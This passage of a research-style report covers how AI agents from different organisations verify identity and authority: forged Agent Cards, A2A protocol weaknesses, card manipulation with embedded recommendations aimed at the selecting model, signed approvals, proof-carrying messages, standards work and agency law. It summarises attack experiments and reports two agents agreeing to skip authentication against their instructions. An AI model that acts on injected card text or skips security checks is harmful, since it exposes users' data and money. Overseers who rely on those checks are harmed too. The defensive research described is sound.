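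In one example, a malicious agent publishes a card that claims a skill in a sensitive field. A client agent finds the card, chooses the agent for that skill, logs in and sends a task containing confidential data. The malicious agent accepts the task, copies the data and returns invented results. If the client passes those results to other agents, the false information spreads. No step breaks a rule of the protocol, so no software reports an error.

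QuickRefund could do the same with the shop's customer records. It would receive names, order details and perhaps card numbers, then report refunds it had never made. The shop might find out only when customers complained.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested a similar case on a sample system from the A2A project, adapted for travel, healthcare and finance. They added an agent whose card looked harmless but whose software did something else. The system did not detect the mismatch in any trial. Its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

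The deception was crude. The false agent's prompt instructed it to multiply every number by between 100 and 1,000 and to add a banner stating that all the data was fabricated. A real attacker would hide the fabrication better. But the system ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a current model might at least detect the banner.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent body attest to individual skills. It would sign a statement linking a skill to a particular agent and key for a limited time, and clients would require that statement before sending a sensitive task. Clients would have to get the body's key from a source they already trust, because an address on the card could lead them to an impostor's key instead.

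Such an attestation still wouldn't show what the agent does with a particular task. The shop could also send a few trial refunds before trusting QuickRefund with real customers. That would expose an agent that can't make refunds, but not one that makes them correctly and also keeps a copy of the data.

### Losing the original sender

*A2ABreak* lists eleven weaknesses. Several concern the identity of the requester rather than that of the agent receiving the request. In one of these, a request loses the original sender's identity as it passes along a chain of agents, which can expose the user's credentials.

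Lotfi and colleagues describe a user who gives a task to agent A. Agent A passes it to agent B, which an attacker controls, and B passes it to agent C. C needs access to an outside service, so it replies that it requires authorization. The reply travels back through B and A to the user. The protocol doesn't record which agent asked or how long the chain is, so the request appears to the user to come from A.

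The user then obtains a credential from the outside service, which doesn't know about the chain either. If the agents forward the credential to C, it passes through B, which can keep and reuse it. Lotfi and colleagues suggest a signed token that names the original user and every agent in the chain, together with credentials that only the intended agent can use, and only with the intended service.

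A related weakness lets one client enter another's conversation. A2A gives each conversation an identifier but no owner, and a server may accept that identifier from any logged-in client. An attacker who learned the identifier of the shop's conversation with its payments agent could add a task to it. The agent would answer using the shop's history, including earlier approvals, and would later read the shop's requests alongside the attacker's messages.

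Lotfi and colleagues reported both problems to the A2A project, whose steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification. They built formal models of three weaknesses (invented skills, lost senders and shared conversations). In each model, the proposed fix prevented an attack that A2A's existing protections allowed. The researchers didn't attack any running systems, and a careful developer could add an ownership check that the protocol doesn't require.

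The list of eleven may not be complete. A language model turned the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks. Three of the researchers manually confirmed 11 of the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automatic checks, for a reported precision of 73.3%. They could count misses only among the candidates the search produced. Their combined score for precision and recall, 84.6%, therefore implies no misses among those candidates, but doesn't rule out other attacks.

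### Manipulated cards on the public web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues identify ten kinds of manipulation, including false skills. Some influence which agent is chosen, by giving the model a direct instruction, making unsupported boasts or addressing the software that checks cards. Others misrepresent what the agent does. A card might advertise skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together, or a supposed weather assistant might offer cryptocurrency transactions. The rest help a card get past checks, for example through lookalike letters, misleading web addresses, missing fields or a lot of filler.

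To see how common these are, the researchers checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read every card independently and agreed on how to classify 300. After discussing the rest, they classified 282 of the 310 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

The malicious card was for an agent called Einstein. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tasks. This was an attempt to influence the model's choice, but Einstein wasn't posing as another agent.

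The survey doesn't show that false skills are rare. The two readers judged the text without testing the agents, so some of the 282 benign cards may describe skills that don't exist. The search also covered only public websites, so it would have missed cards in companies' private registries.

The researchers then built SecCard, which inspects cards before an orchestrator uses them. It checks that the required fields are present, applies fixed rules for signs such as hidden characters, and uses a language model to judge the content. The model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can't make it take any action beyond judging the card.

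The results depended heavily on which model acted as judge. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the harmless cards, so it would be hard to use without a person reviewing its decisions.

A larger test used 60 harmless real cards and ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the originals. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 91%, and the small open-weight model Mistral Nemo caught only 34%. On 260 fully artificial cards, the judges' results ranged from 26% to 92%.

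GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the altered cards with deceptive skills. But a judge that sees only the card has to rely on clues in the text, such as a skill that doesn't fit the agent's stated purpose or a claim that sounds exaggerated. QuickRefund's claim to return money to the original payment card would look the same whether it was true or false. Its card contains no such clues, so SecCard would probably let it through.

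### Forged copies of a genuine card

An attacker can also copy the card of an agent that actually has the skill. Li and colleagues tested whether models could pick the genuine card from a set of copies that each had one small change, such as a Cyrillic letter in the name, a different version number or an altered web address. Five models from 2024 and 2025 chose a copy in 82% to 83% of trials on average, depending on the field of work.

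This sounds like a strong attack, but the prompt showed the model ten cards, and picking one at random would give a copy 90% of the time. When the researchers varied the number of copies, the results were again close to chance:

| Copies beside one genuine card | Model chose a copy | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

The models therefore showed little preference for the copies, which they mostly couldn't tell from the original. An attacker can still exploit this by flooding a registry with copies, since each copy lowers the chance that an orchestrator picks the genuine agent.

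The percentages also overstate how often a task would go to the wrong place. Only one of the nine kinds of change altered the address that receives tasks, so a copy with only a new version number, for example, would still send them to the genuine agent. Also, the only requirement in one of the two published prompts was that the agent be able to do the job, and every copy described its agent as able to do it.

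If the shop already knows which payments firm it wants, ordinary software can solve this problem by checking that the card's address and signing key exactly match a saved record. OpenClaw should have checked permanent user IDs in the same way. A shop looking for a new partner has no such record, and a signature alone wouldn't help, because an impostor can sign its copy of the card with its own key.

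### Who may make which claims

Some false claims on a card are about a competitor. QuickRefund might claim on its card that a rival, PayBack, has stopped processing refunds. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, argue that software can reject such a claim without checking whether it is true, based only on who made it and whom it is about.

They call the right to make a claim "standing". Let *s* be the publisher, *u* the party the claim is about, and *p* the kind of fact claimed. The claim is admissible if

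*s* = *u*, or *s* ∈ AUTHORITY(*p*)

AUTHORITY(*p*) is the set of parties that the platform allows to state that kind of fact about others. For example, a package registry might let recognised security teams report flaws in anyone's software. Every other claim about somebody else is inadmissible.

Louck and colleagues argue that existing defences check the wrong things, so they can work correctly and still let a false claim through. Some check where a text came from, but the publisher really did write it. Others measure how much the text influenced the model's choice, but product descriptions are supposed to influence choices. A third group checks whether the resulting action serves the user's goal, and choosing what appears to be the only working product does serve it.

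The researchers tested the idea on software packages rather than Agent Cards. An agent had to choose between two packages, and the description of the attacker's package made a false claim about the other, such as that it was no longer in development. In one series, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 trials. With a valid signature added, it still did so in 69, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

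Labels didn't solve the problem either. The attack still worked in all 72 trials when each description was clearly marked as its publisher's statement. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced this to 51 trials. Marking the sentence containing the claim as one that must not decide the choice reduced it to 3, and deleting the sentence stopped the attack. In those 3 trials, the agent mistook the registry's note about the claim for an official warning about the honest package.

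Models differ widely in how often such claims change their choices. When the models had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 chose the attacker's package in none of 72 trials, and Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. Across 13 models that only had to name their choice, the attack succeeded in 51% of trials. Deleting the sentence stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had succeeded.

The check seems to interfere little with honest descriptions. It flagged 6 of 645 pairs of real packages or products. In a combined test, the researchers deleted a sentence only where the check had flagged the description. This stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. Deleting every description in full stopped all the attacks but changed 11.5% of the honest choices.

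The rule removes the sentence about PayBack from QuickRefund's card, even if PayBack really had stopped processing refunds, because QuickRefund has no standing to make that claim. But the rule allows the claim that QuickRefund returns money to the original payment card, because that claim is about QuickRefund itself. As written, it would also allow a false statement that a financial regulator had approved QuickRefund. The rule therefore protects honest competitors but does not remove the false skill in *A2ABreak*, so an independent attestation would still be necessary.

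The rule is also hard to apply in practice. A language model has to extract the claims from ordinary prose. Two models that flagged honest descriptions at similar rates agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged. The software must also match each name to the right party, which is harder in a registry full of lookalike cards. A platform that fails to authorize security researchers would delete their genuine warnings.

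### Agent registrations that a person approves

In the cases so far, an agent reads the false description. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) instead describes an attack that deceives a person who approves an outside company's agents. The attack involves Microsoft Entra, the directory where many organisations manage accounts and permissions.

Entra creates agent accounts from templates called blueprints. According to Microsoft, a blueprint has its own credentials and a special permission to create agent identities in a customer's directory. An administrator reviewing a consent request can see which permissions the agents need. Neither that list nor the skills on an Agent Card establish that the publisher is honest.

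If somebody approves an attacker's blueprint, the attacker can create new identities in the organisation's directory without stealing a password (Antipov, *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, 2026). Because the directory itself issued these identities, a service that checks only whether an agent is registered would accept them. Proofpoint's researchers demonstrated the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026), and Proofpoint notes that Entra's agent system inherited many of these opportunities for abuse from the older system for approving applications.

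Approving an honest company's blueprint is also risky. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who adds a credential to a blueprint can use every agent identity created from that blueprint, in every organisation that has approved it.

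## Signed approvals and checks made by the tool

An agent's registered identity does not show that anyone approved the payment it asks for. A payment tool can require separate proof of approval and check it with ordinary software before moving any money. Zhu and colleagues tested this arrangement on tasks like the $100 expense claim, in which the company's own record contradicts the approval reported in a message.

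### Delivery, approval and payment

The experiments follow the three maps in Zhu and colleagues' formal model. Delivering an approval, signing it and requesting the payment are separate powers, so the researchers could change one and keep the others fixed.

The first test varied only the route a message took and kept its final wording the same. None of the 27 comparisons across four models showed a difference that was both at least ten percentage points and unlikely to be chance. When relays could rewrite the message, the route sometimes had a large effect, but the direction depended on the model. Under one approval rule, switching routes lowered the rate of wrongful actions by 33 points with GPT-5.4. The same switch raised the rate by 7 points with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, though that increase could be chance. The wording that reaches the paying agent therefore seems to matter more than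 the route the message took.

### How many signers an attacker needs

The company's policy lists the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough for a payment. The tool accepts a proof, π, only if

Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and *Q* ⊆ *S*(π) for at least one listed group *Q*

Here *S*(π) is the set of signers whose genuine signatures appear in the proof. Every member of at least one listed group must have signed, and each signer counts once, however many signatures it adds. Bind checks that the signatures cover this claim, this version of the record and this action, which rules out an approval for a different expense. Fresh checks that the proof is recent enough.

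The authority cut, κ, is the size of the smallest listed group:

κ = min |*Q*|

The quantity κ is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a valid proof of a false claim. If a manager can approve expenses alone, κ = 1. If the policy requires approval from any two of a manager, an accountant and a finance director, κ = 2.

A policy that always requires the same two signers also has a cut of 2, but it is safer than one that accepts any two of three. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each signer, independently of the others. The chance of compromising both required signers is 0.05², or 0.25%. The chance of compromising at least two of three is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. The two-of-three policy is riskier, but it lets the company approve payments when one signer is away.

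The cut is also accurate only if an attacker has to compromise each signer separately. If the manager's and accountant's keys are on the same server, one break-in gives the attacker both, so the real number is 1. Honest signers must also refuse to sign claims they have no evidence for.

### What signatures do to a model's choices

A signature can influence the agent that reads the approval as well as the tool that checks it. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues wrote two versions of each task with identical text, but the company's hidden record supported the claim in one and contradicted it in the other. The model could take the requested action, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

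In a study of 24 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when they were backed by signed delegation than when they were unsigned. For Nemotron 3 Super, a model from Nvidia, the increase was 33 to 38 points. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by about the same amount, so signed delegation did not make them better at telling true claims from false ones.

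The two models could not have done better, because the text and the signature were the same in both versions. In a company whose signers check the facts, signatures would appear on more true claims than false ones, and it would be reasonable to rely on them. The experiment measures how much an attacker gains, with these two models, by getting a false claim signed. Proof of which model a subagent was running posed a similar danger in Mao and colleagues' tests, where it raised final harm.

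The signed delegation both verified identity and granted authority, so another experiment presented a verified identity without granting authority. The table shows how often each model chose to act on a false claim in 60 tasks.

| Information shown with the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
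| Verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope identity details | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Irrelevant details in the same format | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The verified identity changed nothing for Claude or Llama. But Claude's rate was already as low as possible and Llama's was near its maximum, so the test had little chance of detecting more caution from Claude or more trust from Llama. Nemotron stopped acting on both true and false claims. This may have had little to do with identity, since irrelevant details in the same format also changed its behaviour sharply, but in the opposite direction.

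### Invalid proofs at the tool

In another study, Zhu and colleagues gave each of four models 240 false claims with invalid proofs. Llama requested the action in 54.2% of trials, Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude in none. The tool rejected all 257 requests.

That zero follows from the tool's design. The tool runs the acceptance rule before it acts, and an invalid proof is by definition one that fails the rule. Only a bug, or a way to reach the payment system without passing the check, could have produced a different result. The figure shows the value of putting the check in the tool, since two of the four models would otherwise have made more than half of these payments, but it doesn't measure any skill at spotting attacks.

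Models can notice some defects themselves. In a smaller study of 30 tasks, reusing an out-of-date proof lowered the share of requests by 73 percentage points in GPT-5.4, 40 in Claude, 33 in Nemotron and 3 in Llama. An old date is visible in the text, but a forged signature may look like a genuine one to a model, so the tool has to check the signature cryptographically.

After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the company's current record and let it choose again. It chose a safe step every time. The models were helped by this authoritative record, which they hadn't seen before the refusal, but the result suggests that a tool should return reliable information along with its refusal, since an orchestrator that receives only an error might try again.

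### When the attacker controls a signer

If the manager can approve expenses alone, an attacker with the manager's key can sign a fresh approval for the right expense, and the proof satisfies every part of the rule.

Zhu and colleagues varied how many signers the attacker controlled. Claude never chose to act on a false claim when the attacker had too few signers for a valid proof. It did so in 40.0% of trials when the policy required one signer and one was compromised, and in 33.3% when the policy required two and both were compromised. Nemotron chose to act in 40% to 50% of trials even when no signer was compromised. The authority cut limits which false claims can get past the tool, but it doesn't predict which actions a model will attempt.

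With Llama, no false actions went through until the attacker had enough signers, and then all of them did. This confirms that the mechanism works in one model, but the researchers had selected Llama partly for its behaviour. Claude and Nemotron produced well-formed answers in the pilot, but the researchers excluded them because they failed the behavioural checks.

The tasks were artificial, with simulated signers and no real money, so the study can't show how often such failures happen in companies. The experiments also used different sets of models. An attempt to test delivery, approval and payment together produced no usable results because some relays broke the required message format.

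The tool could catch a false claim that comes with a valid proof by looking up the approval in the company's own records. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining this lookup with checks on the sender and the approval, but they didn't test the combination.

### What other designs prove

The table compares signed approvals with three other kinds of proof that the shop's orchestrator could attach to its refund request.

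| Proof | Who signs | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed approval | Signers named in a policy | Enough of them approved this refund | Whether the facts behind it are true |
| Delegation token | The person who delegates | The agent may act for that person within set limits | Whether that person wants this refund |
| Verifiable credential | A third party | The third party vouches for a fact about the agent | Whether the third party is reliable |
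| Proof-carrying message | A recording service outside the agent's control | A recorded event took place, such as a manager's approval | Whether the situation has since changed |

Delegation tokens build on technology that many websites already use. With OAuth 2.0, a user can let one service read data held by another, as when a calendar imports flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both to agents.

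In one design, the user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. The user's ID token identifies the user, and an agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both tokens, states what the agent may do and sets an expiry date. A service checks all three tokens before it grants access.

A shop manager could use such a token to let the orchestrator request refunds of up to $50 until the end of the month. The payments firm's software would reject the $80 request, regardless of any claim in the message about the finance director. But it would accept a $40 request that the orchestrator had copied from a forged email, because the token covers any refund request the orchestrator makes within those limits. The token would also record what the manager had authorized, which could matter in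 a legal dispute.

The limits must be written in a form that software can enforce. South and colleagues argue that ordinary language is too imprecise for this, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They don't test how accurate the translations would be or whether users would notice mistakes.

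### Credentials without a central identity provider

South and colleagues' tokens depend on an identity provider that both sides trust. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative for agents from different organisations. Each agent creates its own identifier and publishes the matching public key on a shared ledger. The agent proves that it owns the identifier by signing with the private key, which only it holds.

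This establishes only that the same key holder is present each time. To support other claims about itself, the agent presents verifiable credentials, which are statements about it signed by third parties. A bank might state in a credential that a particular agent handles refunds for QuickRefund. The receiving agent's software checks the signature and the link to the identifier, and must then decide whether to trust the bank. The design doesn't specify which issuers to trust. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest that the EU's existing legal framework for trusted issuers of digital identities could be adapted.

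In one prototype, agents from two organisations communicated using A2A. Software tools did the cryptography, but a language model ran each step of the procedure by following instructions in its prompt. The models were older ones from OpenAI. One of them, GPT-4.1, completed the exchange between organisations in nearly every run but often failed at a similar procedure within a single organisation.

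Some agents forgot data they had already received, and others waited for data that never came. In several cases, a model misspelled or dropped a field while copying a credential, which made the signature invalid. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate, but both agents agreed that checking only one side was enough and issued a credential, against their instructions. Language models shouldn't be able to agree to skip a security check, and the team plans to move the exchange of credentials into ordinary software.

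### Messages that carry their evidence

None of these credentials can show whether an agent is telling the truth about what it has done. For example, an agent might request a $120 refund and falsely claim that a person named Alice approved it. Its signature would prove only that it sent the message. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes proof-carrying messages, in which the agent attaches evidence that it couldn't have written itself.

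A separate service, the attesting signer, holds the keys and records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent can't edit. When the agent makes a claim, it attaches the relevant records with a cryptographic proof that they come from the log. The receiver's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim supported only by the agent's own report is never marked as proven.

Linking a record to a claim is difficult. An agent chooses the names of its own tool calls, so it could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a call that only reads a file, get Alice to approve the call, and cite her approval as permission for the refund. An early draft of the protocol accepted this. The current version requires Alice's approval, the request she answered and the record of the call. The receiver can also require proof that the approval covers this particular refund. Ghosh added this check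 after an approval for $5 passed as support for a $50 request in tests.

A signed grant gives an agent authority to act. For example, Alice might sign a grant that lets an agent issue refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If she also allows the agent to delegate, it can give another agent only the same limits or narrower ones. The receiver checks the whole chain of grants back to Alice, which would help with the loss of the original sender that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A.

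Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them false. The protocol accepted 10 of the false messages, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. In those 76 cases, protection depends on the receiving agent not acting on an unproven claim as if it were fact.

All 10 accepted messages relied on real events that were out of date. For example, a program passed its tests, then failed after somebody changed the code, but the sender cited the earlier pass. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence.

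Ghosh also modelled what other protocols would let a receiver check. Plain A2A accepted all 712 false messages because it has no way to check their claims. Signed web requests with protection against replay let through 682. AP2, a payment protocol in which users sign the terms of a purchase, let through 504. Combining AP2 and signed requests with a public log of signed statements still let through 365.

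These comparisons favour Ghosh's design. Ghosh chose the types of false message and built the rival systems from their specifications rather than running their real software. Of the 712 false messages, 450 concerned software tests, websites or files, which AP2 was never meant to cover. Proof-carrying messages support only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file, so they can't prove, for example, that a customer's kettle is broken. An attacker who takes over the attesting signer can fabricate any of this evidence, so the signer has to run outside the agent's control.

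### The cost to honest requests

People often object that such checks stop too much legitimate work, and a result from Zhu and colleagues seems to support this. When the policy required any two of three signers, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims, and at that rate a company would pay almost no genuine expenses.

But the figure probably reflects Claude's caution more than the signature requirement. The other results from that study record Claude's choices rather than a tool's rejections. In the identity experiment, which required no group of signers, Claude acted on none of the true claims. Llama completed every legitimate action under the same two-of-three rule. That 100% is too high as a general estimate because the researchers had excluded more cautious models, but it shows that the rule itself doesn't prevent useful work.

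A company could have ordinary software submit each payment as soon as its proof is complete, so that the model's caution no longer blocks genuine payments. The company would lose a second check, though, because a cautious model might have flagged a strange request that had a valid proof.

Ghosh's tests give a better idea of how the software checks treat honest messages and how long they take. Of 83 honest messages, the receiver accepted 69 outright, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. The 12 cited a genuine approval without asking the receiver to check that it covered the request, so the sender could correct them. The two rejected messages correctly claimed that an agent had reached a website, but the site had returned a "not found" error, which the protocol treated as a failure. Checking a message took about a thousandth of a second, and the sender waited about one second for its evidence.

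Human approval takes more time. South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, so a second signature would add almost no protection. The shop could require human approval only for refunds above $50 and let software enforce the limit on smaller ones. An impostor could still obtain small refunds, so the shop would also need to limit the daily total.

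### Standards work in 2026

Companies that don't know each other can use these proofs only if their software follows the same rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on this in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents.

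Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists OAuth, OpenID Connect and MCP among the standards under consideration. The project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now, so it wouldn't cover how a payments firm should deal with an unfamiliar shop's agent.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session held on 10 November. The demonstration was still at the planning stage then. NIST's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a summary of the comments as available and a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".)

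Respondents to a separate NIST request on securing agents broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are a foundation but don't yet cover everything agents need, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). In a later blog post, NIST argued that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades, and urged developers to start with existing standards. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the blog series in October.

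NIST has made more progress on stolen credentials. In September, it published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how cloud providers and federal agencies should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has published specifications that address parts of the problem. RFC 9421 defines how to sign a web request, and the Agent Network Protocol already uses it. As Ghosh notes, that protocol's documentation warns that authentication alone doesn't imply business authority. RFC 9943 describes public logs of signed statements, and individual contributors have drafted versions for agents' actions. RFC 9943 itself has no rule for deciding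 whether a logged record supports an agent's claim, so a receiver could verify that a record is genuine and still accept it as evidence for something it doesn't show.

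## Legal responsibility when an agent acts on a false instruction

When a forged order gets past every check, the impostor has often disappeared by the time anyone notices. That leaves two innocent parties to argue over the loss: the company whose name or agent the impostor used, and the business that delivered the goods or moved the money. Courts have long handled such disputes about human representatives, mainly through the law of agency.

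### When one person's acts bind another

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a legal agent as a person who agrees to act on behalf of a principal and under that principal's control. A legal agent need not have anything to do with software. The Restatement summarizes US common law, and courts often follow it, although it doesn't bind them.

Suppose the shop from the refund example is a company called Marlow, which employs a human buyer named Priya. An order could bind Marlow in four ways.

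| Doctrine | What binds the principal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act | Marlow tells Priya to order 100 kettles, and she does |
| Apparent authority | An outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority, and the belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct | Marlow introduces Priya to a supplier as its buyer but privately limits her to 100 kettles, and she orders 200 |
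| Estoppel | The principal carelessly or intentionally caused a false belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it, and an outsider justifiably relied on it and lost out | Marlow learns that a stranger is ordering in its name and doesn't warn the supplier |
| Ratification | The principal knowingly accepts an unauthorized act afterwards | Marlow discovers that nobody authorized an order but keeps the kettles and sells them |

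An impostor can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, states that apparent authority "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If a stranger tells a supplier "I buy for Marlow", the supplier would need something Marlow itself did to show apparent authority, such as opening an account for the stranger or paying for the stranger's earlier orders.

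Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Marlow dismisses Priya without telling the supplier, her orders may still bind Marlow until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe she works there. An access token Marlow forgot to cancel could have a similar effect.

Estoppel can make a principal liable even if the principal never indicated that anyone had authority. Carelessness can be enough, so the doctrine is relevant to leaked keys and passwords.

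### Software as the company's tool

Most scholars hold that a program can't be a legal agent. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, applies this even to programs that act as intermediaries. A legal agency relationship requires consent and creates duties that a court can enforce against the legal agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a person who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150, and who may have to pay the extra $50. A program has no money to pay with and no reason to fear a penalty.

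Courts can usually hold a company responsible without calling its software a legal agent, because they can treat the software's output as the company's own act. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, enacted by the West Virginia Legislature as *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature*, attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Either side can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. If a business programs a computer to order goods when stock runs low, the orders count as the business's own. Under section 14, enacted by the Maine Legislature as *Automated transaction*, two programs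 can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, took a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. Its official guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, Article 7 applies it. Otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out. The article determines who an action is attributed to, but it doesn't settle liability, establish who really sent a message or displace the law of agency.

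The Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada reached a similar result through the law of negligence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A passenger had booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later told him that he couldn't.

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed the passenger a duty of care and had negligently given him inaccurate information, and that he lost money by relying on it. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission". The decision supports holding a company responsible for what its own software tells customers, though it came from a small-claims tribunal. It offers less guidance on cases where an outsider has manipulated the software, because nobody had deceived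 Air Canada's chatbot.

### An order from a deceived purchasing agent

Marlow's finance orchestrator tells its purchasing agent what to buy. An impostor sends the purchasing agent a message in the orchestrator's name, and the agent orders 500 kettles for $10,000 from a regular supplier. The supplier delivers the kettles to a warehouse the impostor has rented, and the impostor disappears with them.

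Marlow probably has to pay. The supplier dealt with Marlow's genuine agent through the usual account and never saw the false message. Under UETA, the lack of human review doesn't invalidate the contract, and the order came from software that Marlow runs.

The result would probably be the same if the impostor had fooled Priya instead. She would have lacked actual authority, because the instruction didn't come from Marlow, but the supplier could have relied on her apparent authority as Marlow's buyer.

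Marlow's best argument is that the order was the impostor's act. That argument would be stronger if an intruder had broken into the system and typed the order, because evidence of a break-in can rebut attribution to Marlow. Here the software worked as designed, although the impostor benefited.

The UNCITRAL text leaves the same uncertainty, because an impostor also "uses" the purchasing agent in a sense. According to the guide, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The impostor benefited, but Marlow deployed the agent and controlled its settings. Deployment and control should probably count for more, since Marlow could have authenticated its internal messages and the supplier could not.

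The most important fact that could change this outcome is what the supplier knew. The Model Law's optional article 8 deals with unexpected actions, including those caused by third-party interference. The supplier couldn't rely on the order if both of these conditions held:

- Marlow could not reasonably have expected the order.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that Marlow did not expect it.

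An order 50 times the usual size, for delivery to a new address, might meet the second condition. The first could be harder to meet now that attacks on agents are well known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. The paper is discussing negligence, but a supplier could make the same argument about what Marlow should have expected.

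US contract law has no software-specific equivalent of article 8, but it sometimes lets a party cancel a contract made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. This rule is harder to apply if the supplier also uses software to accept orders, because the supplier's staff may not have known about the order.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts in such a case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had cancelled trades that computer programs made at abnormal prices after a fault on its platform. It argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. A majority of four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

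According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the majority asked whether the programmer who wrote the other party's trading software knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer in question. It also asked whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. The appeal court also considered what the programmer knew from then until the contract was formed, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains.

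Applied to Marlow, this approach would make the supplier's design choices matter. A supplier that built its software to accept suspicious orders without question would be in a weaker position than one whose software missed an unusual fraud. The longer period would also matter if the supplier's staff learned of similar frauds after installing the software but before it accepted the order.

Even if Marlow has to pay the supplier, it may have a claim against the company that provided its agent software. That claim would be much stronger if the platform itself had confirmed a false identity, as with ServiceNow's flaw, than if Marlow had made a mistake in its own settings. The Model Law leaves these claims to other law.

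### A stranger who claims to act for the company

In the second case, the impostor never contacts Marlow. The impostor's agent messages the supplier's agent over A2A and claims to be buying for Marlow. The supplier's agent accepts the claim and ships $10,000 worth of kettles to the impostor. Marlow first learns of the order when the invoice arrives.

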